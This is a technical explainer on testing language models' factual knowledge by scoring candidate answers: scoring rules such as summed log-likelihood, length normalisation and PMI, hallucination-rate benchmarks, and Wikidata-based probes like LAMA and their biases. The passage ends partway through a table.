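# Testing what language models know by scoring candidate answers instead of generating text

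## What a likelihood probe is and how it differs from checking generated text

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots use these probabilities to write by picking a continuation, appending it and repeating. The model also gives probabilities to text that somebody else wrote, so a tester can examine what it has learned without having it generate anything. In a likelihood probe, the tester supplies several versions of a statement, one true and the others false, and looks up which version the model gives the highest probability. These versions are called candidate answers. In the more familiar generation-based check, the model writes an answer or a longer passage, and the tester judges whether it is true.

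Likelihood probes are one kind of test for the knowledge stored in a language model. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such tests, describes a probe as a model plus a dataset of true facts, with inputs that point to each fact ("Dante was born in ...") and reference answers ("Florence"). Some methods in the survey train the model further before testing it, which could teach it the facts being tested. A likelihood probe does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

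### Scoring a text the model did not write

Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The split varies by model. For example, one version of BERT, an early Google model, breaks "Togo" into two tokens, while another keeps it whole. At each position, a model outputs a next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. These probabilities add up to 1.

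The chain rule of probability turns these separate predictions into a score for a whole text. The probability of a sequence of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood of the text:

$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

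Suppose a model splits "Kampala" into "Kamp" and "ala". It gives "Kamp" a probability of 0.4 after "The capital of Uganda is", and it gives "ala" a probability of 0.95 once "Kamp" has been added. The whole name has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, and its log-likelihood is −0.92 − 0.05 = −0.97. Testers add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities because the product for a long text becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

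Scoring and generating text use the same computation, in which the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program then selects one of these tokens, often at random in proportion to the probabilities. A tester scoring a supplied text instead looks up the probability of the token that comes next in it. This involves no random selection, so chance does not affect the score.

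An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Each is zero or negative, so adding tokens can never raise the score, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. To compensate, some testers divide the score by the number of tokens (length normalisation), and others subtract the score the answer gets without the question (pointwise mutual information, or PMI).

### Four capitals for Uganda

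*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), a benchmark that ranks candidate answers this way, illustrates the procedure with the template "The capital of Uganda is ..." and four city names. The model scores the four complete sentences made by putting each name into the template. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores, assuming they are natural logarithms.

| Candidate | Log-likelihood of the sentence | Probability relative to Kampala | Share among the four |
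| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kampala | −6.2 | 1 | 65% |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 0.41 | 26% |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 0.11 | 7% |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 0.03 | 2% |

The scores cover whole sentences, although only the city name is of interest. This does no harm to the ranking. Writing $t$ for the template and $a$ for the answer, Wiland and colleagues note that

$$\log P(a\mid t)=\log P(a,t)-\log P(t)$$

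and the last term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in any comparison.

To get the shares, the tester converts each score back into a probability and divides it by the total for the four sentences. The Kampala sentence has a probability of $e^{-6.2}$, or about 1 in 490, and all four together come to roughly 0.3%. Such small numbers are normal because they measure how probable a whole sentence is among all the text that could have appeared instead, including sentences unrelated to Uganda. Dividing by the total removes this information and leaves only how probable the four names are relative to one another.

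The 65% depends on which other candidates the tester listed, so it is not the model's confidence that Kampala is the capital. Without Bandar Seri Begawan, Kampala's share rises to 88%, though the model hasn't changed. Without Kampala, Bandar Seri Begawan's share is 75%, which a careless reader could mistake for a firm belief in a falsehood. Entebbe, the seat of the colonial government, is a more tempting error than Buenos Aires. If it were on the list and its sentence scored −6.5, Kampala would still come first, but with only 44%. Only the ratio between two given candidates is unaffected by the rest of the list, so Kampala's sentence stays about two and a half times as probable as Bandar Seri Begawan's.

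BEAR ignores the shares and checks only whether the true sentence ranks first. That result also depends on the list of candidates, since a true answer ranks first more easily when the alternatives are weak. One common safeguard, which Youssef and colleagues describe as "typed querying", is to include only candidates of the right kind, so that a sentence about the world's smallest country is compared only with versions that name other countries.

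### Base, instruction-tuned and masked models

Developers first train a model to predict text, usually on a large collection of web pages and books. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with another question, as if the text came from a quiz sheet. Further training to answer requests turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Both kinds usually process text from left to right, so the chain rule applies to both in the same form. But the further training changes the probabilities, and a score from one kind does not apply to the other.

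Masked models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so they don't produce a left-to-right sequence of predictions to multiply together. The log-likelihood of a whole sentence is therefore not clearly defined for them. The usual substitute is a pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester hides each token in turn, records the probability the model gives that token given the rest of the sentence, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities.

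In this simple form the substitute favours words that the model splits into several tokens. The pieces "Kamp" and "ala", for example, are each easy to guess when the other is visible, so even a rare name can get a misleadingly high score. Wiland and colleagues use a correction that Kauf and Ivanova proposed in 2023, which also hides any later tokens of the same word. This lets BEAR test masked models and left-to-right models on the same facts. The raw scores of the two types still mean different things, so BEAR compares how often each model ranks the true sentence first.

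### Two meanings of "factual"

A statement can be factual because it agrees with the world or because it agrees with a document that the model received. These two standards can easily conflict. Suppose a model summarises a travel brochure that wrongly gives Entebbe as Uganda's capital. A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the brochure but false about the world. Replacing Entebbe with Kampala, the actual capital, would correct the error but misreport the brochure.

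Published tests use both senses. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines factuality as consistency with real-world facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the other sense in Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal benchmark, where judges compare each piece of legal work with the task's source documents and give no credit to work with a material hallucination. A likelihood probe can test either. To test agreement with the world, the tester scores the candidates after a question or an unfinished sentence, as in the Uganda example. To test agreement with a document, the tester places the document before the candidates and checks whether the one it supports scores highest. The generation-based checks below test agreement with the world.

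### Grading short answers

The simpler generation-based check asks a question with one short correct answer and compares the model's reply with a reference. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, is a current example, with questions drawn from authoritative sources across 42 topics, such as areas of law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tool. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

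A second language model grades the replies. For example, the reference answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct because it lacks the required precision, and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that the tested model cannot be certain without consulting a table counts as not attempted.

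The benchmark's best-known figure is its hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. If $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions, then

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers are false.

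The autumn 2026 results come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 questions. They are not comparable with the 2025 scores because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra got the second-highest share of questions right, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

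Fable 5.2 itself makes the point more sharply. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it leads with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so simple arithmetic recovers the remaining figures for this model and the others:

| Model and effort setting | Correct, per 100 questions | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
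| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 but has a higher hallucination rate, because the rate divides wrong answers by total failures and Fable 5.2 has fewer failures. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The rate describes how a model tends to answer, so one also needs its accuracy to learn anything about what it knows.

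### Checking long text claim by claim

A biography or a travel plan has no single reference answer, so a tester has to break it into parts and check each one. VERIFY, the procedure in FactBench, uses a language model for each step. It splits the response into small units and sorts them by type, setting aside questions, instructions and disclaimers. It rewrites each remaining unit to make sense alone, such as by replacing "it was released that year" with the product and the date. It then searches the web, refining its queries over five rounds, and labels the unit supported, unsupported or undecidable.

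The third label exists because much of what models write resists a verdict. "The RTX 3060 has a memory bandwidth of 360 Gbps" is a claim about a graphics card that a search can settle. Whether the difference from another card is "relatively small" depends on what one counts as small. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues count an undecidable unit as half an error, and with $V$ verifiable units in the response their score is

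$$H=\frac{\text{unsupported}+0.5\times\text{undecidable}}{\sqrt{V}}$$

A response with 16 verifiable units, of which two are unsupported and two undecidable, scores 3/4 = 0.75. If the same four lapses occur among 64 units, the score halves to 3/8. A plain error rate would fall to a quarter, so the square root limits how much a model can offset its mistakes by adding safe statements. The result still depends on automatic judgements, and an error in splitting, searching or labelling can be mistaken for an error by the tested model. A likelihood probe needs no judge once the candidates exist, but the tester must have access to the model's probabilities.

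### Who picks the facts, and what the tester sees

In a likelihood probe, the tester chooses both the fact and the false answers it is compared with. AA-Omniscience fixes the question but leaves the answer open, so the model may reply with a figure that no tester would have thought to list. Claim-by-claim checking also lets the model choose which facts to state. Two models given the same request can make entirely different claims, and a fact that a model leaves out is never checked.

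A model can decline to answer only when it generates text. AA-Omniscience explicitly tells models to decline when they don't know the answer, so it relies on their ability to follow instructions and is poorly suited to base models. In a likelihood probe, one candidate nearly always scores highest, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. With four candidates, the true one would rank first a quarter of the time by chance. The closest equivalent to declining is a narrow gap between the scores, which the tester has to notice.

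A likelihood probe also shows how close the candidates were, which a grader can't see from generated text. If the Uganda model had written "Kampala", a grader would have marked it correct without seeing that Bandar Seri Begawan had two-fifths of Kampala's probability. If it had written something else, AA-Omniscience would have counted Kampala as something the model doesn't know, even if Kampala was a close second. But the probe covers only the names on its list. Kampala can score higher than three other capitals even when the model would have written a fifth name, or no name at all.

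## How a candidate is scored, and what moves the score besides truth

The Uganda example ranked its four sentences by summed log-likelihood. Other ways of turning token probabilities into a score can put a different candidate first. A model gives high probabilities to text that people are likely to write, which depends only partly on whether the text is true. Short answers, common words and standard phrasings also score well, whether or not they are correct. The other scoring rules are designed to remove some of these effects.

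### Sums, means and PMI

Let $x$ be the text before the candidate, such as a question, an unfinished sentence or a document, and let $a$ be a candidate with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$. Its summed log-likelihood is

$$S(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The length-normalised log-likelihood is the mean log-probability per token, $S(a)/T$. Raising $e$ to this power gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge hidden in language models, uses this version. If the two tokens of "Kampala" have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.95, the whole word has a probability of 0.38, but the geometric mean is 0.62.

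Some testers divide by the number of characters instead. The LM Evaluation Harness, a common program for running such tests, offers division by bytes. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, notes that the two are nearly equivalent for most English text. Both have the advantage of not depending on how a particular model splits words into tokens.

PMI measures how much the text $x$ raises the candidate's score:

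$$\mathrm{PMI}(a)=S(a)-S_0(a)$$

Here $S_0(a)$ is the candidate's summed log-likelihood without $x$. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that this baseline varies widely when no text precedes the answer. They therefore put a short neutral string $u$, such as "the answer is:", before the answer and call the resulting score domain-conditional PMI.

Dividing PMI by the number of tokens gives its length-normalised form:

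$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log P(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})-\log P(a_t\mid u,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Big]$$

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule, with $u$ left empty, for FIB, a benchmark that compares true and false summaries of news articles. The printed formula puts the logarithm outside the sum, which must be a mistake. For "Kampala" it would add 0.4 and 0.95 and take the logarithm of 1.35. The result would be positive, which a log-likelihood cannot be. The paper's prose describes an average over tokens, as above.

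The rules can disagree completely. Take three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Tokens | Sum with the question | Sum without it | Mean | PMI | PMI per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | **−6** | −9 | −3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | −7 | −8 | **−1.75** | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 | −8 | −14 | −2.67 | **6** | **2** |

A has the highest sum, B the highest mean, and C the highest PMI in both forms, but the table doesn't show which candidate is true. B behaves like a stock phrase. It is long and fairly probable with or without the question, which raises its probability by a factor of only 2.7 ($e^1$). The question raises C's probability by a factor of about 400 ($e^6$), but C is still the least probable of the three.

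Converting the scores into shares, as in the Uganda example, gives A 67% on the sums, B 59% on the means and C 95% on PMI. Only the shares from the sums come from the model's own probabilities for the candidates. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a PMI score turned back into a "probability" can exceed 1.

### The substitute for masked models

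Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, write the pseudo-log-likelihood, the substitute that hides one token at a time, as

$$\mathrm{PLL}(w)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_{\setminus t})$$

where $w_{\setminus t}$ is the whole sentence with token $t$ hidden. Each token needs its own copy of the sentence, so a sentence of twelve tokens takes twelve runs of the model.

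Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, write their correction for words that split into several tokens as

$$\mathrm{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(w)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_{\setminus\{t,\dots,e(t)\}})$$

where $e(t)$ is the position of the last token in the same word. BERT breaks "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". To score "so", the tester hides all three pieces. To score "uven", the tester shows "so" and hides the rest.

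Kauf and Ivanova tried both versions on short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir", in which BERT split about a fifth of the words. Under the original formula, sentences with more tokens tended to get higher scores, the opposite of what happens in a left-to-right model. The correction reversed this tendency and brought BERT's scores much closer to those of GPT-2, an early left-to-right model from OpenAI. Hiding every piece of the word each time gave split words scores that were too low. On BLiMP, a grammar test made of closely matched sentence pairs, one large masked model scored between 85.9% and 87.5%, depending on the scoring rule. The difference is small because the paired sentences are nearly identical, which left little room for the scoring rule to affect the result.

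Masked models also differ in which words the tester has to score. In a left-to-right model, the words before the answer add the same amount to every candidate's score. A masked model predicts "capital" and "Uganda" using the answer as context, so these words add more to the score when the answer fits. Scoring only the answer's tokens saves most of the computing, but Wiland and colleagues found that it significantly lowered accuracy on BEAR.

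### Many wordings of one answer

A model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different wordings of the same answer compete with each other. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the tester lists "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" scores higher, because most of the model's probability for the right country goes to wordings that are not on the list.

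Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned this idea into a quantity. For each candidate $a$, let $G_a$ be the set of all wordings with the same meaning, including $a$ itself. The amount of competition is

$$\mathrm{SFC}=\sum_{a}\big(P(G_a\mid x)-P(a\mid x)\big)$$

Nobody can list every wording, so this is impossible to compute directly. But it can't be larger than the probability left over once the listed candidates have had theirs. If $M$ is the total probability of the candidates, then $\mathrm{SFC}\le 1-M$. Competition cannot have changed the winner if

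$$1-M< P(\text{first})-P(\text{second})$$

Suppose the top candidate has a probability of 0.55, the runner-up has 0.35, and the other candidates have none. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45 and still lose. If the leftover probability were larger than the gap between the two, synonyms could change the winner, but they wouldn't necessarily, because some of the leftover may belong to words that aren't synonyms of any candidate. After "The capital of Uganda is", for example, a good deal of it belongs to words like "a", "located" and "not".

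Holtzman and colleagues proposed PMI as the remedy. One of their examples asks for the cause of "The bar closed". Two equally good answers, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM", have log-likelihoods of about −16 and −20, a factor of more than 50 in probability for a trivial change of wording. When the model instead scores "the bar closed" after each reason, both come out at about −12. The string is now the same in both cases, so no wordings compete. Bayes' theorem connects this reversal to PMI:

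$$\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(a)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x)}$$

Since $P(x)$ is the same for every candidate, ranking answers by PMI ranks them by how probable each would make the question. This is the reasoning behind the rule, although a real model satisfies the equation only approximately.

To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed all the questions in COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions. If competition between wordings lowers the plain sum's accuracy, the sum should do better on the reversed version. They interpreted their results as showing this, but the results are mixed. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the sum's accuracy rose for four, stayed level for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. With that model, PMI scored 89.2% on the original questions. Reversing a question also makes it read less naturally, which may hide some of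 the gain. PMI clearly helped on COPA, but the experiment doesn't establish that it helped by removing competition.

Wiegreffe and colleagues add that PMI creates a competition of its own. An answer that fits many questions, such as "Paris", has a high probability without any question, so PMI lowers its score even where it is right. They also tried to reduce competition more directly by listing the candidates in the prompt and adding solved examples. With instruction-tuned models and two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions. But for some base models, accuracy fell substantially even as the listed answers gained probability, which suggests that competition was not what had limited their accuracy. Where a model did benefit from the list, applying PMI as well generally made accuracy worse.

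A tester can go further and list the answers beside the letters A, B, C and D, then score only the letters. The candidates are then equally long and nearly equally common. But the model must connect each answer to its label, and Qian and colleagues found this format the least informative for base models with two billion parameters, which had not learned to make that connection. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) tested seven models on choosing the best hint in a task adapted from a board game. When the options were labeled, reordering them gave no measurable evidence that the models chose by content.

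### Word frequency and tokenisation

Common words have an advantage that doesn't depend on the question. Kauf and Ivanova placed single words after the neutral phrase "My word is" and found that more frequent words scored higher, both with GPT-2 and with the corrected BERT score. A false answer can therefore outscore a true one because it is a more common word or name.

PMI subtracts this advantage if the neutral string gives a fair estimate of it. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the mean does something similar by accident. Tokenisers keep common words whole and split rare ones, so most tokens are roughly equally frequent. The number of tokens in an answer is therefore a crude measure of its rarity, and dividing by it partly corrects for that rarity. This would explain why the mean often works, which the older literature justified with little more than a general concern about length.

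The drawback is that token counts differ between models. Wiland and colleagues checked 194 country names and found that one version of BERT splits 32% of them into multiple tokens, another version splits 27%, and RoBERTa, a later masked model, splits 88%. Differences in mean scores between models are therefore partly due to their tokenisers.

Formatting also affects the score. A space before a word can change how the tokenizer splits it. With an instruction-tuned model, the answer has to go inside the hidden markers that structure a conversation. *Inside-Out* places these markers exactly as they would appear if the model had written the candidate. Otherwise, a low score could partly reflect an unfamiliar format rather than an unlikely answer.

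The tester can avoid the length problem by choosing candidates with the same number of tokens, though few factual questions have false answers that match the true one in length. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at, uses answers of equal token length, such as "16-bit". The sum and the mean of the token log-probabilities then rank the candidates in the same order. Differences in how common the answers are can still affect their scores.

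### What the comparisons found

Wiland and colleagues compared sums with means on BEAR and found that means generally did worse. They attribute this to long words, whose later pieces are easy to predict from the earlier ones. After "so" and "uven", the final "ir" is almost certain, and its near-zero log-probability pulls the average up. The word "gift" is a single token, so it has no later pieces to raise its average. This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the Kampala sentence about Uganda has 7 tokens and a sum of −6.2, and the Bandar Seri Begawan sentence has 11 tokens and a sum of −7.1. The sums rank Kampala first, but the means are −0.89 and −0.65, which puts Bandar Seri Begawan first.

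Sums beat means, but they are still biased by length. Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, applied BEAR's scoring method to 500 questions about relations between words, such as what kind of thing a deer is, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The longer the correct answer, the lower it tended to rank. Their text gives the correlation as 0.484, but their plot gives 0.609. The plot is right, because the p-value it reports, $3.84\times10^{-52}$, fits a correlation of 0.609 with 500 questions, whereas 0.484 would give about $10^{-30}$. A correlation of 0.609 means that length accounts for 37% of the variation in rank, compared with 23% for the lower figure.

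Some of that 37% may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, since longer terms are often rarer and a model may have learned less about them. Jinno and colleagues assume that difficulty does not depend on length, and they point out that their own method, DEER, shows no correlation (0.005). DEER compares the model's internal representations of question and answer, but it also gives the model a description of each candidate, which could make up for missing knowledge of rare terms. On BEAR, a preference for short names mostly turns correct answers into errors. It can't inflate a model's result much, because each name in a list is the right answer equally often.

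Holtzman and colleagues ran the broadest of the early comparisons, on 16 sets of questions. Depending on the size of the model, PMI came first or tied for first on between 62% and 87% of them. The exceptions are as informative as the average. These are the percentages correct for the largest GPT-3 on four sets with, in nearly every case, four options:

| Questions | Answers scored without the question | Sum | Mean | PMI |
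| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | **58.0** |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | **45.5** |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 36.2 | **73.5** | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 43.5 | 57.6 | **77.2** | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, ranking the answers without the question scores far below the 25% or so that guessing would get, so the false answers there tend to sound likelier on their own. PMI subtracts this misleading advantage and gains almost 25 points over the sum. On ARC Easy, the true answers already sound likelier, often because they are stock phrases from textbooks, so PMI removes a helpful clue. It is debatable whether that clue should count, because a model that picks the right answer without reading the question may recognise a familiar sentence without knowing which question it answers.

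Tam and colleagues compared four scoring rules on FIB, which tests the other meaning of "factual", agreement with a document. Length-normalised PMI was best overall at separating true summaries from false ones, but plain log-likelihood did better on two kinds of false summary. The first kind came from a program that swaps names or negates verbs in a true summary. These edits often read badly, and Tam and colleagues suspect that the awkward wording alone lowers their likelihood. If so, the better result is weak evidence that the model detected the contradiction. The second kind consisted of sentences copied word for word from the article. A specific sentence is very improbable on its own but easy to predict with the article in view, so copying produces a high PMI whether or not the summary is faithful.

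Such results have led testers to change rules from one benchmark to the next. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, reports that PMI raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 from 48.4% to 54.2% on one task and lowered it from 81.4% to 74.7% on another. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the plain sum for one benchmark, division by characters for five and PMI for three. Changing rules is defensible when the reason concerns the questions, such as answers of very uneven length. It is harder to defend choosing a rule because it gave the highest accuracy, since a rule can raise accuracy by exploiting differences between true and false answers that have nothing to do with truth.

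Qian and colleagues followed 26 base models, each with two billion parameters, through training in four languages. They judged set-ups by whether scores rose steadily, stood clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently, rather than by accuracy. Dividing by characters came out narrowly ahead, winning 55% of its pairings with other rules. On separating the small models from chance, PMI won 66% of its pairings, but its scores seldom rose steadily during training. With three models of seven to nine billion parameters, that 66% fell to 17%. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to settle the matter, but the result agrees with Wiegreffe and colleagues, who three years earlier had expected PMI to become less useful as models improved.

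In one example, Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups that differed in scoring rule, question format and a few other choices. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the model that came first in one came last in the other. A true answer that wins on the sum, the mean and PMI is much less likely to have won because of length or word frequency than one that wins on a single rule. If it wins on only one, the tester needs to have had a reason to choose that rule before seeing the result.

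### Getting hold of the probabilities

All of these rules need the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone who can run the model can get these probabilities by feeding in the question and the candidate together. A left-to-right model computes them for every position in one pass.

Researchers can score answers with a commercial model only if the company's interface returns the model's probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues could do this with GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface in 2021. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (March 2026), a set of multiple-choice questions in higher mathematics, ranked the answers by log-likelihood for models with public weights, but had the closed models write their answers because their probabilities were not accessible. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable, since a written answer also depends on whether the model follows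 the instructions.

An interface that returns some probabilities may still not return enough to score every candidate. If it reports them only for text the model generates, the tester can't score a candidate the model did not write. If it lists only the most probable next tokens, a one-token answer gets a score only when it is on the list, and a longer answer needs a separate request for each token, with the earlier tokens included in the input. Rare but true answers are the most likely to be missing from the list. When one is missing, PMI can't be computed for it either, because PMI requires the answer's score both with and without the question. BEAR, FIB and DEER avoided these problems by testing models with public weights.

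## Benchmarks that rank candidate answers to a stored fact

Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Uganda, *has capital*, Kampala. This format lets testers produce likelihood probes in bulk. They write one template per relation, have a program fill in the subjects, and compare the probabilities a model gives to different objects. "Factual" here means agreement with the world, although in practice testers check answers against the database.

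### LAMA

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the benchmark that most later work builds on or criticizes. Its largest part, the only one most later studies use, has 34,039 Wikidata facts across 41 relations. Each fact becomes a fill-in sentence, such as "Dante was born in ____". The candidate answers are about 21,000 single tokens in every tested model's vocabulary. A model gets the fact right if it gives the correct token the highest probability.

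BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, got 32.3% of the facts right, and the correct token was among its top ten about 60% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%. Petroni and colleagues also tested a program that extracts facts from text, giving it Wikipedia sentences known to state the tested facts. It scored 33.8% under generous rules that could credit a correct answer even if the program had misread who or what the sentence was about. BERT-large nearly matched that score without seeing the sentences during the test.

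Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models might become a viable alternative to databases extracted from text. They also called their scores a lower bound on what the models know, because a model that missed a fact with their template might get it right with a different one.

BERT-large's accuracy varied widely between relations. On the two relations that link countries and other regions to their capitals, it scored 74.5%, while always giving the most common answer would score 1.8%. On relations where a subject can have several correct objects, such as neighbouring countries, it scored 24.3%, barely above the 22.0% from always giving the most common answer. The result for capitals is therefore much better evidence of stored facts than the overall average. However, when discussing a smaller set of birthplaces and dates, Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might only have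 learned which names tend to occur together.

### Right answers without the fact

LAMA's correct answers are very unevenly distributed. "Antarctica" is the correct answer to 72% of its questions about continents, because random sampling from Wikidata turned up many tiny islands that few texts mention. "French" is the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages. A model that always ranks "Antarctica" first after the words "is located in" will score 72% on the continent questions without using the subject.

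This can happen with real models. A 2021 study by Cao, Lin and colleagues found that predictions often depended on the prompt rather than on knowledge of the subject, as they summarise in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022). For the 2021 study they built WikiUNI, a version of LAMA in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often. But Wiland and colleagues point out that seven of WikiUNI's 41 relations supply more than half of its facts.

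Names can also reveal the answer. A model can guess that Apple makes the Apple Watch, or that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome, without having learned either fact. Poerner and colleagues created a harder subset of LAMA by removing questions whose names gave away the answer. According to Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, scores 31.1% on the full set and 21.8% on this subset, where always choosing the most common answer scores 23.8%. BERT may still have learned many of these facts, but its average score on the subset is not evidence of that.

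Restricting answers to single tokens also makes the test easier. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) note in *KAMEL* that the tokens shared by several models are mostly frequent words, so LAMA's geographical answers tend to be countries and large cities instead of villages. The restriction also makes LAMA hard to use with newer models. Wiland and colleagues calculate that one version of RoBERTa would lose an average of 63% of the questions per relation, and 90% of those asking for a capital, because it splits the answers into several tokens.

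Other flaws lower the score. After "English bulldog is a subclass of", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, but LAMA's answer was "dog". It also gave an Australian politician's party as "Labour" instead of "Labor". Some questions have several correct answers, such as which countries border Germany. Petroni and colleagues removed the other correct answers they had on record before ranking, but this does not help when a correct answer is missing from the records or spelled differently. Because some flaws raise the score and others lower it, a LAMA score is not a dependable lower bound on what a model knows.

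### Prompts that learn the answers

A prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's score. Cao and colleagues raised BERT-large's score on one relation from 3.9% to 65.4% by changing only the prompt. Several teams wrote programs to search for better prompts, using Wikidata facts that were not in LAMA as training data. LPAQA collected phrases from text, paraphrased them, and kept the ones that worked. AutoPrompt chose tokens that raised the probability of the correct answers, even when the resulting prompt was gibberish.

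Zhong and colleagues took this further with OptiPrompt, which doesn't use words at all. A model turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it, and OptiPrompt adjusts the vectors of the prompt directly. For each relation, it looks for the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D}\log P(o\mid s,v_1,\dots,v_m)$$

where $D$ is the set of practice facts, $s$ is a subject and $o$ is its correct object. BERT's own weights stay the same. With these prompts, BERT-base scored 48.6% on LAMA, 17.5 points more than with the hand-written templates.

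BERT may not have held all these extra facts from the start, because it could have picked up some answers from patterns in the practice facts. The practice facts don't overlap with the test, and knowing where Dante was born doesn't help with where John Donne was born, but a model can learn from hundreds of practice facts about one relation which answers are common. Zhong and colleagues found that always choosing the most common practice answer scores 17.3% on LAMA. A simple classifier that also learns which words in a subject's name go with which answers scores 24.6%. On the "member of" relation it reaches 59.6%, apparently because it learned that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

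These programs contain no language model, so they only show that the shortcut exists. To test whether tuned prompts use it, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned. OptiPrompt still found prompts that got some facts right, mostly by making the network produce the most common answer. AutoPrompt got nothing right, but with the trained BERT, its prompt for positions people have held produced "bishop" for every subject in LAMA.

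Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA in two. A fact counted as easy if the simple classifier, or a BERT model with randomised weights that they trained on the practice facts, could predict it. The rest counted as hard. These are BERT-base's scores with each kind of prompt:

| Facts | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
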